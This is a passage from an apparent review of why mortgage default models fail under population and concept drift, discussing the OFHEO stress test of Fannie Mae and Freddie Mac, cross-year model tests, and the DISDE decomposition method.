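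The recorded relation can also change without any change in who borrows. Suppose two people have the same credit score, but their lender knows that one has a 4% chance of default and the other 12%. It charges the first 8% interest and the second 10%. Later it ignores what it knows and charges both 9%. The borrowers are the same and neither has become riskier, but a default model that used the interest rate to tell them apart now gives both an 8% chance of default. Its average forecast is still correct, but it can no longer rank the two by risk. A characteristic the lender chooses, such as the interest rate, is therefore a less stable input than one that describes the borrower.

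### Failures after private securitization collapsed

Kiefer and Mayock call securitization an unsatisfying explanation because default models also failed after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. For example, a model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2009 predicted 42% too many defaults among those from 2015, even when it used the actual house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates.

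This shows that a default model can fail without a boom in private securitization. Securitization may still have done harm before 2007, because the same kind of failure can have different causes in different periods. The errors also differ in direction, since lost soft information should make a model predict too few defaults, whereas the 2009 model predicted too many.

By 2019, lenders had not gone back to keeping most of their loans. Kiefer and Mayock report that private securities held about 42% of new first mortgages in 2006 and 2% in the first nine months of 2019. But in 2019 another 61% went to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or securities backed by the government agency Ginnie Mae, and lenders kept only 37%. They point out that lenders now deal repeatedly with a few well-informed institutions, which may give lenders more reason to check borrowers than they had when selling to anonymous investors.

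The objection most weakens the claim that the growth in error from 2001 to 2006 measures the effect of securitization. If ordinary changes in the economy can produce errors of 40% or more, they probably also contributed to the earlier failures. But they less easily explain why errors grew much faster for borrowers who had not documented their income, among loans made in the same years and largely the same zip codes.

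## The regulator's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

From 2002 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), a US regulator, used a default model to decide how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a company becomes insolvent. OFHEO's director called the test "state-of-the-art" when both companies passed it the first time. Both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the requirement was in force, through June 2008. That September the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

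*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The two main faults it finds are that OFHEO never re-estimated the model or added variables to it while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a slump in house prices.

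### From mortgages to required capital

A 1992 law required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy credit losses and large swings in interest rates. The losses had to be reasonably related to the worst that any sizable region had suffered. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001) chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. Every quarter, OFHEO ran the test in five steps:

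1. Take the mortgages that the company owns or guarantees, plus any it has already promised to buy, and assume it does no other new business.
2. Assume that house prices everywhere follow the path they took in Texas and its neighboring states from 1984 to 1993. Run one scenario in which interest rates rise and another in which they fall.
3. Predict how many loans will default and how many borrowers will repay early in each of the next 40 quarters.
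4. Set the losses on defaults against the company's income.
5. Find the starting capital that would keep the company solvent throughout the worse scenario, and add 30% for management and operations risk.

The test assumed large losses on each default. Suppose a borrower owes $100,000 at 6% interest on a house worth $100,000 according to the price index. The test assumed that the house would sell for $61,000 after foreclosure, and that foreclosing on, maintaining and selling it would cost $20,000. With four months of unpaid interest, the loss is about $61,000, before discounting and any mortgage insurance.

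Borrowers who keep paying generate guarantee fees, which Frame and colleagues put at 0.20% of the balance a year. If projected fees exceed projected losses, the loans need no capital under the test. Regardless of the test result, the law required capital of at least 0.45% of guaranteed mortgages, which Frame and colleagues use as their benchmark.

### The default and prepayment equations

In any quarter, a loan can default, end through early repayment, or continue. OFHEO modeled the three outcomes together, because a loan that the borrower has repaid can no longer default. If x is the list of a loan's characteristics, the probabilities are

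P(default) = exp(β·x) / (1 + exp(β·x) + exp(γ·x))

P(early repayment) = exp(γ·x) / (1 + exp(β·x) + exp(γ·x))

where β and γ are the coefficients for default and early repayment. The default equation used the loan's age, its original loan-to-value ratio, whether the owner was an investor, and whether the borrower had passed up an earlier chance to refinance at a much lower rate. It also used the probability of negative equity. The prepayment equation added the gap between the loan's interest rate and current rates, the gap between long-term and short-term rates, and the size of the loan relative to others in its state.

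The model used a probability of negative equity because a regional price index gives only a rough value for any one house. If L is the current loan-to-value ratio according to the index, and σ measures how widely individual prices spread around it, the probability is

Φ(ln(L) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 10%, a borrower who owes 90% of the estimated value has about a 15% chance of negative equity. OFHEO sorted these probabilities into eight bands. Moving from the lowest band to the highest multiplied the odds of defaulting, relative to continuing, by 11.

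OFHEO fitted the equations to a 10% sample of the two companies' loans made from 1979 to 1997, using payment records up to 1999. Frame and colleagues did not have those records, so they fitted the same equations to data from 1994 to 2000 from mortgage servicers, the firms that collect borrowers' payments. Most of the coefficients they reported were close to OFHEO's. The relation between the characteristics in the equations and default therefore seems to have been fairly stable until 2000, although the two periods overlap.

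### Original parameters with actual house prices

Frame and colleagues tested the model's equations using the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, as Gerardi and colleagues had done with subprime loans. With its original parameters, the model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% for forecasts made in both late 2007 and 2008. The actual rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%, respectively.

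An earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), gives quarterly figures. In June 2008, the actual default rate was 0.53% and the predicted rate was 0.14%. The model also predicted too few defaults before the crash, when the actual rate averaged about 1.5 times the predicted one. But only about 0.1% of loans defaulted each quarter in those years, so the gap was a few hundredths of a percentage point and easy to overlook.

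### Re-estimated parameters

Frame and colleagues then refitted the same equations every quarter to the latest seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. In late 2008, actual defaults were about 1.5 times the updated model's prediction, compared with almost four times the original model's.

The coefficients on the original loan-to-value ratio changed most. In data from before 2000, loans with a ratio above 90% were about four times as likely to default as loans with a ratio below 60%. By the end of 2008, the updated model put them at 16 times as likely.

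This looks like concept drift, but the model's broad bands may have produced some of it. The highest band includes every borrower with at least a 35% probability of negative equity. With a price spread of 10%, that covers both a borrower who owes 97% of the house's value and one who owes 140%. As prices fell, more borrowers in that band would have been deep in negative equity, which would have raised its default rate without any change in behavior. Those who had made small down payments would have owed the most relative to the house's value, which would also have raised the coefficient on the original loan-to-value ratio.

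Refitting also works only after defaults have begun, and the updated model's forecasts rose later than actual defaults did. A regulator at the time would have faced a longer delay, because Frame and colleagues count a default only if foreclosure is complete but date it back to the borrower's last payment. OFHEO's timetable allowed 17 months between the last payment and foreclosure, so in late 2007 nobody could have known which of that year's missed payments would end in foreclosure. OFHEO might therefore not have been able to halve the error, unless it had used an earlier sign of trouble such as loans 90 days behind.

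### Variables the model left out

The original model had no credit scores, loan documentation or unemployment rates, and its house price indexes each covered a group of states. Frame and colleagues added the missing variables to the updated model and replaced the regional indexes with county ones. The new model predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010.

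Adding county house prices and unemployment to the model changed the predicted default rate the most, while credit scores and documentation hardly changed it. Credit scores therefore did little for the model's calibration, but Frame and colleagues found that they improved its ranking of borrowers the most, as measured by the AUC. Without the new variables, the AUC had been between 0.79 and 0.82.

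One reason is that the scores of new borrowers fell only slightly. The lowest-scoring tenth of loans went to borrowers with scores below about 650 in 1999 and below 625 in 2007. Servicers also rarely recorded scores before 2002, so the model's estimate of their effect was based on few years of data.

The shares of the miss attributed to old parameters and to missing variables, half each, could depend on which fault Frame and colleagues corrected first. County prices are also a better measure of something the model already included, rather than a missing variable. Still, the results suggest that local economic conditions accounted for much of the error that remained after re-estimation, and recorded changes in borrowers' credit quality for little of it.

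### The assumed path of house prices

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell to 11% below their starting level, or 13% below their peak. Actual national prices were down 9% ten quarters after the end of 2006 and eventually fell by almost 18%.

Frame and colleagues criticize the scenario's initial rise because loans are most likely to default in their first few years, and the rise delayed the stress until many loans had passed that age. They do not blame OFHEO for failing to anticipate the full 18%, which few market analysts expected either. A test severe enough to rule out every failure might also not be worth imposing.

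Write f₀ for the default rate that the original parameters predict and f₁ for the rate that re-estimated parameters predict. Let p₀ be the house prices OFHEO assumed and p₁ the actual ones. The total change from correcting both is

f₁(p₁) − f₀(p₀) = [f₀(p₁) − f₀(p₀)] + [f₁(p₁) − f₀(p₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of a wrong input, and the second is the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and default. As with the invented lender, correcting the parameters first could give a different split between the two effects.

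Using actual prices raised the predicted ten-year default rate by about 2 percentage points in every quarter studied. Re-estimating the parameters raised it by 1 to 3 points up to 2006, and by about 6 points at the end of 2008. The two faults were therefore about equally serious before the crash, and the old parameters became the bigger problem only once the crash was under way.

The same is true of the date the test would have raised an alarm. The next table shows when projected losses on the 30-year fixed-rate loans would first have exceeded the legal minimum of 0.45%.

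| Model | With OFHEO's price path | With the actual price path |
|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated parameters | fourth quarter of 2007 | around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | near the end of 2007 | second half of 2006 |

Correcting only the prices would have brought the warning forward to the same quarter as correcting only the parameters. Slides that Frame and colleagues presented in 2013 rank stale data as by far the most important cause of the failure. That ranking fits the default forecasts of 2008 but not the timing of the warning. The right-hand column relies on hindsight about prices.

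The projected loss depended much more on the model. For the third quarter of 2008, with OFHEO's price path, the original parameters imply a loss of 0.51% of the loans' balance. Re-estimated parameters raise this to 1.70%, and the added variables raise it to about 3.70%.

None of these figures is OFHEO's own. The agency adjusted its predicted default rates to match the losses of the 1983 and 1984 loans, and Frame and colleagues had to leave those adjustments out. They doubt that the omission makes a material difference.

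A regulator cannot tell from higher-than-projected losses alone whether the test assumed the wrong house prices or the relation between prices and defaults changed. The remedies differ. A wrong price assumption requires a harsher scenario, which refitting the equations will not provide. If the relation has changed, the model will predict the wrong default rate even with a perfect price forecast. Rerunning the old model with actual prices separates the two errors, though the error that remains also includes the effects of missing variables and poorly measured prices.

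### Projected losses by vintage

Frame and colleagues break down projected losses, rather than defaults, by vintage. The figures below are percentages of the amount originally lent and are based on OFHEO's price path. Negative values mean projected fees exceed losses.

| Year the loan was made | Original model, end of 2006 | Improved model, end of 2006 | Original model, third quarter of 2008 | Improved model, third quarter of 2008 |
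|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | −0.43 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.31 |
| 2004 | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 1.37 |
| 2005 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 3.03 |
| 2006 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 5.58 |
| 2007 | – | – | 1.63 | 5.61 |

The improved model, with re-estimated parameters and added variables, correctly projected the largest losses for the 2006 and 2007 vintages, which accounted for more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008. But at the end of 2006 it projected a loss of only 0.76% on 2006 loans. This was less than a seventh of its projection in the third quarter of 2008, when house prices had fallen and its data included new defaults.

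### Loans the companies had not yet bought

Even the improved model, run with actual prices, implies the companies could have survived the same slump without any capital if it had begun two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because their data show only a modest decline in lending standards over those two years.

They trace the result to the test's assumption that the companies would take on no new business. A test run in 2005 covered loans whose borrowers had mostly built up equity, but left out the 2006 and 2007 loans that the companies would go on to buy. In effect, OFHEO assumed there would be no future population drift. The law at first required OFHEO to exclude new business, but allowed it to change this four years after issuing the rule. In 2002, however, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against including new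 business because any assumptions about it would be speculative.

### Why OFHEO left the equations alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. The agency published every equation and coefficient, and had to invite public comment before changing them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also powerful lobbyists, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. Frame and colleagues think these pressures explain why OFHEO left the model unchanged.

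OFHEO was able to amend the rule. Its *Risk-Based Capital* (2002) changed the treatment of loans on apartment buildings and of the risk that the companies' trading partners would fail, and the agency made further technical amendments in 2006. But a new default equation might have raised the companies' required capital and would probably have met more resistance.

Because the model was published, the companies could also see which risks carried no extra capital charge. Two loans with the same loan-to-value ratio, for example, needed the same capital even if one borrower had a much lower credit score. Frame and colleagues argue that this let the companies take on risks that the model missed. That would be a case of the Lucas critique, but credit scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the companies did not exploit this particular gap much.

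## Models trained in one period and tested in another

OFHEO kept the same default equation for six years, but a default model's predictions can become very inaccurate after one year. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate model to the loans of each year from 2004 to 2016 and tested each model on the loans of all the other years.

### Thirteen years of loans

The data come from mortgage servicers and cover between 37% and 70% of the US market. Unlike the data in most of the subprime studies, they include loans that lenders kept. A loan counts as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or entered foreclosure. The inputs include the credit score, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio. For each pair of years, the error is

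100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

These are some of the results for home-purchase loans, using logistic regression:

| Model fitted to loans of | Applied to loans of | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −37% |
| 2007 | 2006 | +47% |
| 2007 | 2015 | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | −84% |
| 2012 | 2013 | +5% |
| 2012 | 2016 | −20% |

Errors were small between years with similar economies and large between years with different ones, whichever year came first.

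The errors also imply a split of the fall in the default rate between population drift and concept drift. The rate was 11.8% for 2007 loans and 1.4% for 2015 loans. An error of +363% means that the 2007 model predicted a rate of about 6.6% for the 2015 loans. By the 2007 model, then, safer borrowers account for 5.2 points, about half of the fall. The 2015 model predicted less than 1.9% for the 2007 loans, so at 2015 default rates the change in borrowers accounts for less than half a point. As with the invented lender, both splits are correct, but here the borrowers' contribution differs between them by a factor of more than ten.

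Kiefer and Mayock then added three economic inputs: the changes in county house prices, county unemployment and national mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan was made. No lender could have known these, so the results show how well a model would do if its economic forecasts were always right. The error of the 2006 model on 2007 loans shrank from −37% to −12%. But the 2005 model still predicted 109% too many defaults among 2015 loans, and the 2015 model predicted 74% too few among 2005 loans.

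The random forest usually made larger errors than the logistic regression, even though it is more flexible. It combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts loans by a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can find thresholds and combinations that a logistic regression misses. In one test, the forest fitted to 2007 loans, the worst year in the data, predicted only 543 defaults among the 2015 loans, which had 9,619.

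This is weak evidence against flexible models, because the two methods counted defaults differently, and the forest's total can be wrong even without drift. The logistic regression adds up probabilities, so 100 loans that each have a 5% risk of default count as five expected defaults. Kiefer and Mayock trained each tree in the forest on equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults, and counted a loan as a default only if at least 70% of the trees voted that way. The same 100 loans could therefore count as no defaults.

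### Why the coefficients changed

Kiefer and Mayock argue that the characteristics in a default model do not cause default directly. They help predict a later event that does, such as negative equity combined with a lost income. In simplified form, for loans made in year s,

default = β₀ + β₁ × event

event = δ₀ₛ + δ₁ₛ × characteristic

Substituting the second line into the first gives

default = (β₀ + β₁δ₀ₛ) + β₁δ₁ₛ × characteristic

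A lender that regresses default on the characteristic estimates β₁δ₁ₛ, which changes whenever δ₁ₛ does, even if borrowers always respond to negative equity and lost income in the same way. When house prices are rising, few people fall into negative equity whatever they borrowed, so δ₁ₛ for the loan-to-value ratio is small. When prices fall by 10%, a borrower who started with a ratio of 95% owes more than the house is worth and one who started at 70% does not, so δ₁ₛ is larger. The coefficients that An and colleagues found to be unstable between 2003 and 2006 could have changed for this reason.

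Loan records rarely show what happens to a household after it borrows, so Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of the same American families every two years. They studied homeowners with mortgages who had not moved between interviews. In the 1999 to 2003 surveys, homeowners whose combined loan-to-value ratio was 10 percentage points higher were about 1 percentage point more likely to have negative equity two years later. The difference was 3.8 points in 2007 and 5.3 points in 2009, then fell to 1.5 points by 2015.

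Mortgage payments relative to income were much more stable. A family that spent 17% of its income on its mortgage could expect to spend between 15% and 16% two years later, whichever survey it took part in.

Among families who took out their mortgage in 2007, 2% reported negative equity that year and 25% did in 2009. This group included only 108 families, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the larger sample of all mortgages shows the same pattern.

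The survey supports the claim that δ₁ₛ changed. It doesn't show that β₁ stayed the same, because the analysis does not include defaults. Weaker screening or a change in who applied could also have altered the coefficients.

Kiefer and Mayock also suggest that borrowers' expectations matter, citing research that shows people choose their down payments partly by how they expect house prices to change, and that this relation varies over the housing cycle. The same loan-to-value ratio can therefore reflect different price expectations in different years.

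### Training on good and bad years together

Next, Kiefer and Mayock left out one year at a time, fitted a model to the other twelve years, and tested it on the year they had left out. The table gives the errors for home-purchase loans.

| Year left out | Logistic, no economic inputs | Logistic, with economic inputs | Random forest, with economic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +47% | −7% | +119% |
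| 2007 | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2009 | +17% | +32% | +189% |
| 2012 | +68% | −1% | +4% |
| 2015 | +111% | +32% | −27% |

They conclude that training on a mix of good and bad years usually helps a logistic regression avoid the largest errors but does little for the random forest. The gain is much bigger when the model also has economic inputs. Across all 13 years, the average size of the logistic model's error was 61% without these inputs and 14% with them. Without them, a model fitted to many years gives each kind of borrower roughly an average default rate, which is too high for good years and too low for bad ones.

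The economic inputs were also not enough without the mixed data. Models with these inputs that were trained on only one year's loans underpredicted defaults among 2007 loans by 51% on average. The shortfall was 4% when the training data included 2006 and 2008 loans, which had also faced falling prices.

A lender in 2007 could not have achieved this result, because the test used later loans and the actual path of the economy. For some refinancing loans, even with economic inputs, the logistic model predicted about four times the actual number of defaults for 2014 and between six and seven times for 2015.

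### What economic inputs do to concept drift

Adding economic variables to a model can turn concept drift into population drift, just as adding a borrower's current equity does. Let x be the recorded characteristics and z a measure of the economy, such as the change in house prices. If P(Y | x, z) never changes, a slump only moves borrowers to values of z where default is more common.

Including house price growth in a model helps only if the training data cover the values seen in the test period. If house prices rose by between 2% and 12% a year in the training data, a 10% fall lies outside that range, and the prediction depends on the form of the model. A logistic regression extends its fitted curve to the new value. A decision tree gives the 10% fall the same prediction as the 2% rise, because it has no training data below 2% to separate them. Gerardi and colleagues' curve happened to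 extend well to negative equity.

Adding more loans from the same few years does not give a model a wider range of national economic conditions to learn from. The national unemployment rate has one value a month, so two years of data contain at most 24 values, even with a million borrowers. County or state figures add variation, but they cannot show what happens in a national slump if the data do not include one.

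### Boom loans tested on the crash

Tan tested two ways of giving a model the same economic information, namely national unemployment and the change in house prices over a year. Both figures are available when the model scores a loan, unlike the later outcomes in Kiefer and Mayock's test. Tan trained the model on Fannie Mae loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested it on 134,556 loans made from 2007 to 2009. The model scores each loan after its first 12 months, using characteristics such as the credit score and six measures recorded monthly, including how far the borrower is behind on payments.

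The first way was to add the two series as ordinary columns, alongside the credit score and the rest. The second was to let them control how the model summarizes a payment history. In simplified form, the summary after month t is

eₜ = a(zₜ) × eₜ₋₁ + c(zₜ) × g(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the month's payment record, and g turns it into a number that never falls as the record gets worse. The economy, zₜ, determines a, the weight on the old summary, and c, the weight on the new month. Suppose a missed payment adds 1 to the summary. Three months later it contributes 0.125 if a is 0.5, and 0.73 if a is 0.9. The model can therefore learn to treat an old missed payment as more serious in a recession. Because c is never negative and a is always positive, a worse payment history can never lower the risk score, a condition lenders often have to meet.

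The ordinary columns slightly reduced the AUC on the crash loans, but the second method raised it from about 0.857. The ranges below come from training the recurrent part of the model several times, each from a different random starting point.

| Test loans | How the model used the economy | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 2007–09 | Ordinary columns | −0.002 |
| Fannie Mae, 2007–09 | In the payment summaries | +0.015 to +0.021 |
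| Freddie Mac, 2007–09 | In the payment summaries | +0.006 to +0.013 |
| Fannie Mae, 2020–21 | In the payment summaries | +0.004 to +0.005 |
| Freddie Mac, 2020–21 | In the payment summaries | +0.001 to +0.002 |

The last range is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Freddie Mac result for 2007–09 is a useful check because it uses different loans, but those loans went through the same crash.

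Tan attributes the failure of the ordinary columns to decision trees that learned their split points from boom-era loans. When the training and test loans came from the same years, these columns raised the AUC by about 0.017, slightly more than the payment summaries did. A lender that tested the model only on a random sample of its existing loans would therefore have chosen the ordinary columns, which failed in the crash.

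The gains also depend on averaging the scores from five versions of the model that turns the summaries and other inputs into a risk score. With single versions, the change in AUC on the Fannie Mae crash loans ranged from −0.011 to +0.018. Replacing the economic series with the calendar date lowered the AUC by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, so the economic information itself mattered.

The training data included some defaults that happened during the crash, so calling this a model trained on the boom is slightly misleading. A loan made in late 2005 reached its twelfth month in late 2006, and its outcome window ran to late 2008. A lender scoring the first 2007 loans in early 2008 would not yet have known about all of those crash defaults. When Tan trained the model only on 2004 loans, whose outcome windows closed by the end of 2007, the gain was 0.004 in one run and 0.009 in another.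 Tan attributes this result to the economy varying too little over one year's loans, but the loss of the early crash outcomes may also have contributed.

### Better ranking between vintages

The improvement came mainly from ranking loans of different vintages against each other. In a further test, state-level economic data did not reliably improve the ranking of borrowers within the same vintage.

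This can raise the AUC. Suppose a lender made equal numbers of loans in 2007 and 2009, and 10% of the first group and 2% of the second defaulted. A model that used only the year of each loan would have an AUC of 0.68, even though it would give all borrowers from the same year the same score. Such a model would help an investor choose between vintages, but it would not help a lender choose among this month's applicants. The lender could not use Tan's score for that either, because the score requires a year of payments.

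*Recalibration* adjusts a model's predictions to match observed default rates. It could also correct the relative risk of different vintages, but only once enough borrowers had defaulted. The first 2007 loans reached their twelfth month in early 2008, and 24-month outcomes for the whole 2007 vintage were complete in early 2010. A lender could recalibrate sooner by using an earlier outcome, such as falling 60 days behind within six months, but would still have to wait for the first missed payments. Tan's method responds as soon as new unemployment and house-price figures are available. But Tan treats the scores as a ranking, so the results do not show whether the predicted default rates were right.

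A model that relies on economic conditions can also fail, because the relation between the economy and default can change too. Unemployment reached 14.8% in 2020, but only 0.7% of the 2020 loans in the Fannie Mae test and 1.0% of the 2021 loans defaulted. House prices were rising, and a federal law let many borrowers postpone payments. The law also changed how servicers recorded missed payments. A model that had learned the relation between unemployment and default from 2008 data would probably have predicted far too many defaults.

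### A survival model with simulated drift

In *Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk*, Peng and Lessmann (2026) compared reweighting and recalibration. They took samples of Freddie Mac loans from 2000, 2010, 2020 and 2021 and altered the records to create drift. In their "sudden" version, interest rates rise by one percentage point, loan-to-value ratios rise by a fifth, and the share of loans behind on payments in a given month jumps from 2.5% to 10%. Other versions change the data gradually or in yearly cycles.

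Their survival model starts with a default hazard and adds three parts. The first measures how far each borrower's balance is above or below schedule and whether the gap is growing. The second gives each loan age its own baseline risk. The third is isotonic calibration, which replaces the predictions with the best-fitting values that keep borrowers in the same order. Starting in a loan's twelfth month, the model predicts every three months whether the borrower will default in the next 12 months.

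The table shows results for the 2020 loans under sudden drift. Probability error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.

| Version of the model | AUC | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard model alone | 0.699 | 0.220 |
| With the balance measure | 0.805 | 0.186 |
| With the balance measure, reweighted | 0.806 | 0.105 |
| With the balance measure and loan-age terms | 0.812 | 0.182 |
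| The same, recalibrated | 0.812 | 0.102 |

The balance measure improved the ranking most. Reweighting and recalibration greatly reduced the probability error but barely changed the ranking. The full model also beat XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, which had an AUC of 0.794 and an error of 0.126.

These results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real crash. Peng and Lessmann divided the data by loan, not by date, so the training loans had been through the same simulated shock as the test loans. They also counted any missed payment as a default. If 10% of loans were marked late at random each month, 72% would be marked at least once in a year, so the simulated "defaults" are not comparable to foreclosures, which are rare.

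The benefit of reweighting is hard to interpret for the same reason. The weights are supposed to make the training loans resemble the test loans, but splitting the data by loan should already make the two groups similar. Another version, which gave more weight to observations from later in a loan's life, reduced the error by the same amount. Both versions probably changed something else, perhaps the relative weight of defaults and non-defaults.

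Peng and Lessmann write that their model consistently outperforms the alternatives, but their results for 2000 loans do not support this. Under sudden drift, XGBoost had a slightly higher AUC than their model (0.750 against 0.748). Under cyclical drift, a standard survival model also had a higher AUC than theirs (0.659 against 0.627).

### Which repair suits which drift

Recalibration, reweighting and retraining each work for a different problem. Recalibration keeps the old model and adjusts its output. Reweighting refits the model to old loans, giving more weight to those that resemble the current ones. Retraining fits the model to loans with newer outcomes.

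| What changed | Suitable repair | Recent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of borrowers, and the model is right for each kind | None | None |
| Mix of borrowers, and the model has the wrong form | Reweight, or use a more flexible model | None |
| Default odds, by a similar factor for everyone | Recalibrate | Some |
| Default rates, much more for some borrowers than others | Retrain | Many, for each kind of borrower |
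| The economy, within the range of past data | Add economic inputs | None, if their effect is stable |
| An unrecorded trait | Start recording it, and recalibrate meanwhile | Some now, many later |

The invented lender's default rates rose from 2% to 5% for type A and from 10% to 20% for type B. Reweighting would not help, because 10% of the old type B loans defaulted, however much weight they receive. Recalibration works well, since multiplying everyone's odds of default by about 2.34 brings the average prediction to the actual 11.0%, with predicted rates of 4.6% for type A and 20.6% for type B.

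Reweighting suits the earlier case in which loans defaulted at 1%, 2% and 6% at loan-to-value ratios of 70%, 80% and 90%. A straight line fitted to the old mix predicted about 3% at 90%. Reweighting the old loans so that half are at 90% and a quarter at each of the other ratios raises that prediction to 5.7%. But if only 100 of the old loans were at 90%, the new prediction would depend on about six defaults, and if none were, reweighting would be impossible.

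Recalibration needs fewer recent outcomes than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. Estimating a 5% default rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 loans. That might be enough for a lender to recalibrate, but estimating separate rates for 20 kinds of borrower would take that many loans for each kind. A regression needs fewer because it assumes that similar borrowers have similar risks. But if the effect of the loan-to-value ratio has tripled, recalibration can correct the average prediction and still underestimate the risk of high-ratio loans and overestimate the risk of low-ratio ones.

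The choice between retraining on recent loans and keeping older ones also depends on how long the change will last. A lender that retrained only on 2007 loans would have had a model of a crash, and Kiefer and Mayock's results show that such a model fitted the recovery badly. If the economy caused the change, it is safer to keep the older loans and add economic inputs. Rajan and colleagues argue that keeping the older loans would make the forecasts worse if lenders had stopped checking applicants.

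## Current methods for splitting a fall in model performance

A lender has to know which kind of drift it has before it can choose between recalibration, reweighting and retraining. A small table is enough to identify the drift when there are only two types of borrower. But when loans have 30 recorded characteristics, most combinations occur in only a handful of loans, and many occur in only one of the two periods. Several recent methods deal with this problem, including DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), by Cai and colleagues.

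### Comparing only borrowers who appear in both periods

If a lender made no loans at a 95% loan-to-value ratio in the first period, an analyst cannot observe how often such loans would have defaulted then. The analyst can therefore compare default rates directly only on the common support, the kinds of borrower found in both periods.

DISDE therefore measures concept drift on an artificial mix of borrowers called the *shared distribution*. If p(x) is the share of borrowers of kind x in the first period and q(x) is their share in the second, the shared distribution is

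s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The right-hand side is zero if either share is zero, and close to the smaller share if one is much smaller than the other. Borrowers therefore get a large weight only if they are common in both periods.

Write e(x) for the model's average error on borrowers of kind x in the first period and e′(x) for its average error on them in the second. The change in the overall error is then the sum of three terms:

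Σ q e′ − Σ p e = Σ (s − p) e + Σ s (e′ − e) + Σ (q − s) e′

The first term changes the old mix to the shared mix while keeping the old errors. The second measures concept drift by keeping the shared mix and changing the old errors to the new ones. The third changes the shared mix to the new mix while keeping the new errors.

Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each term. If the first term is large, the new population contains more of the borrowers for whom the model always predicted poorly, and reweighting the old data may help. If the second term is large, the lender needs new outcome data or additional characteristics. If the third term is large, the model predicts poorly for borrowers who used to be rare or absent, and the lender needs data on them.

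### The three terms for the invented lender

The simplest possible model for the invented lender with borrowers of type A and type B predicts that nobody will default. It is wrong exactly when a borrower defaults, so its error equals the default rate, which rose from 3.6% to 11.0%.

The formula gives 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.343 for type A and 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.133 for type B. Scaling these values to add up to 100% gives a shared mix of 72% type A and 28% type B.

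| Step | Share of type A and type B | Default rates | Overall rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80%, 20% | old | 3.60% | – |
| Move to the shared mix | 72%, 28% | old | 4.24% | +0.64 |
| Change the default rates | 72%, 28% | new | 9.20% | +4.96 |
| Move to the new mix | 60%, 40% | new | 11.00% | +1.80 |

Population drift accounts for 0.64 + 1.80 = 2.44 points and concept drift for 4.96. Both figures lie between the results of the two simple orders, because DISDE changes part of the mix before the default rates and the rest afterwards.

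The shared distribution can be defined in more than one way. Cai and colleagues also consider using the smaller of p and q, which gives a mix of 75% and 25% and concept drift of 4.75 points. Another option is to use p + q for every kind of borrower that is reasonably common in both periods, which gives a mix of 70% and 30% and concept drift of 5.1 points, the same as Kitagawa's averaged split. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the choice made little difference to the conclusions.

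The third term can include concept drift that nobody can measure. Suppose the lender had also started lending to type C borrowers, whom it used to refuse, and 30% of them defaulted. Type C would have no weight in the shared mix, so its entire effect would go into the third term and count as population drift. But if only 15% of these borrowers would have defaulted under the earlier conditions, half of their defaults came from the change in conditions.

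Even on the common support, the third term can include more than the effect of a change in the mix. The lender's original model forecast a default rate 5.8 points too low in the second period. If the error is defined as the outcome minus the forecast, DISDE splits this shortfall into 0, 4.96 and 0.84 points. The third term, 0.84, counts as population drift, although a change in the mix alone would have caused no shortfall. It arises because type B, whose default rate rose more, also became more common.

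DISDE also cannot detect an unrecorded trait. If the lender had recorded which type B borrowers had insecure work, the three terms would be 0.62, 2.31 and 4.48 points. The concept drift term would fall by more than half, even though the loans and defaults were the same.

### Getting the weights from a classifier

With many characteristics, analysts cannot estimate p(x) and q(x) by counting. DISDE avoids estimating them separately by training a second model, a classifier that guesses which period a loan comes from:

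1. Pool equal numbers of loans from the two periods and label each loan with its period.
2. Train the classifier to predict the period from the recorded characteristics, without using the outcomes.
3. Weight each early loan by its estimated probability of being a late one, and each late loan by its estimated probability of being an early one.
4. Calculate the default model's weighted average error in each period. These two figures, with the two unweighted averages, give the three terms.

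In the invented example, a perfect classifier would give a type A loan a 0.6 / 1.4 = 43% probability of coming from the late sample, and a type B loan 67%. Weighting 80 early loans of type A and 20 of type B by these probabilities gives totals of 34.3 and 13.3, which is the shared mix of 72% and 28%. If the samples differ in size, an extra factor in the weights corrects for it.

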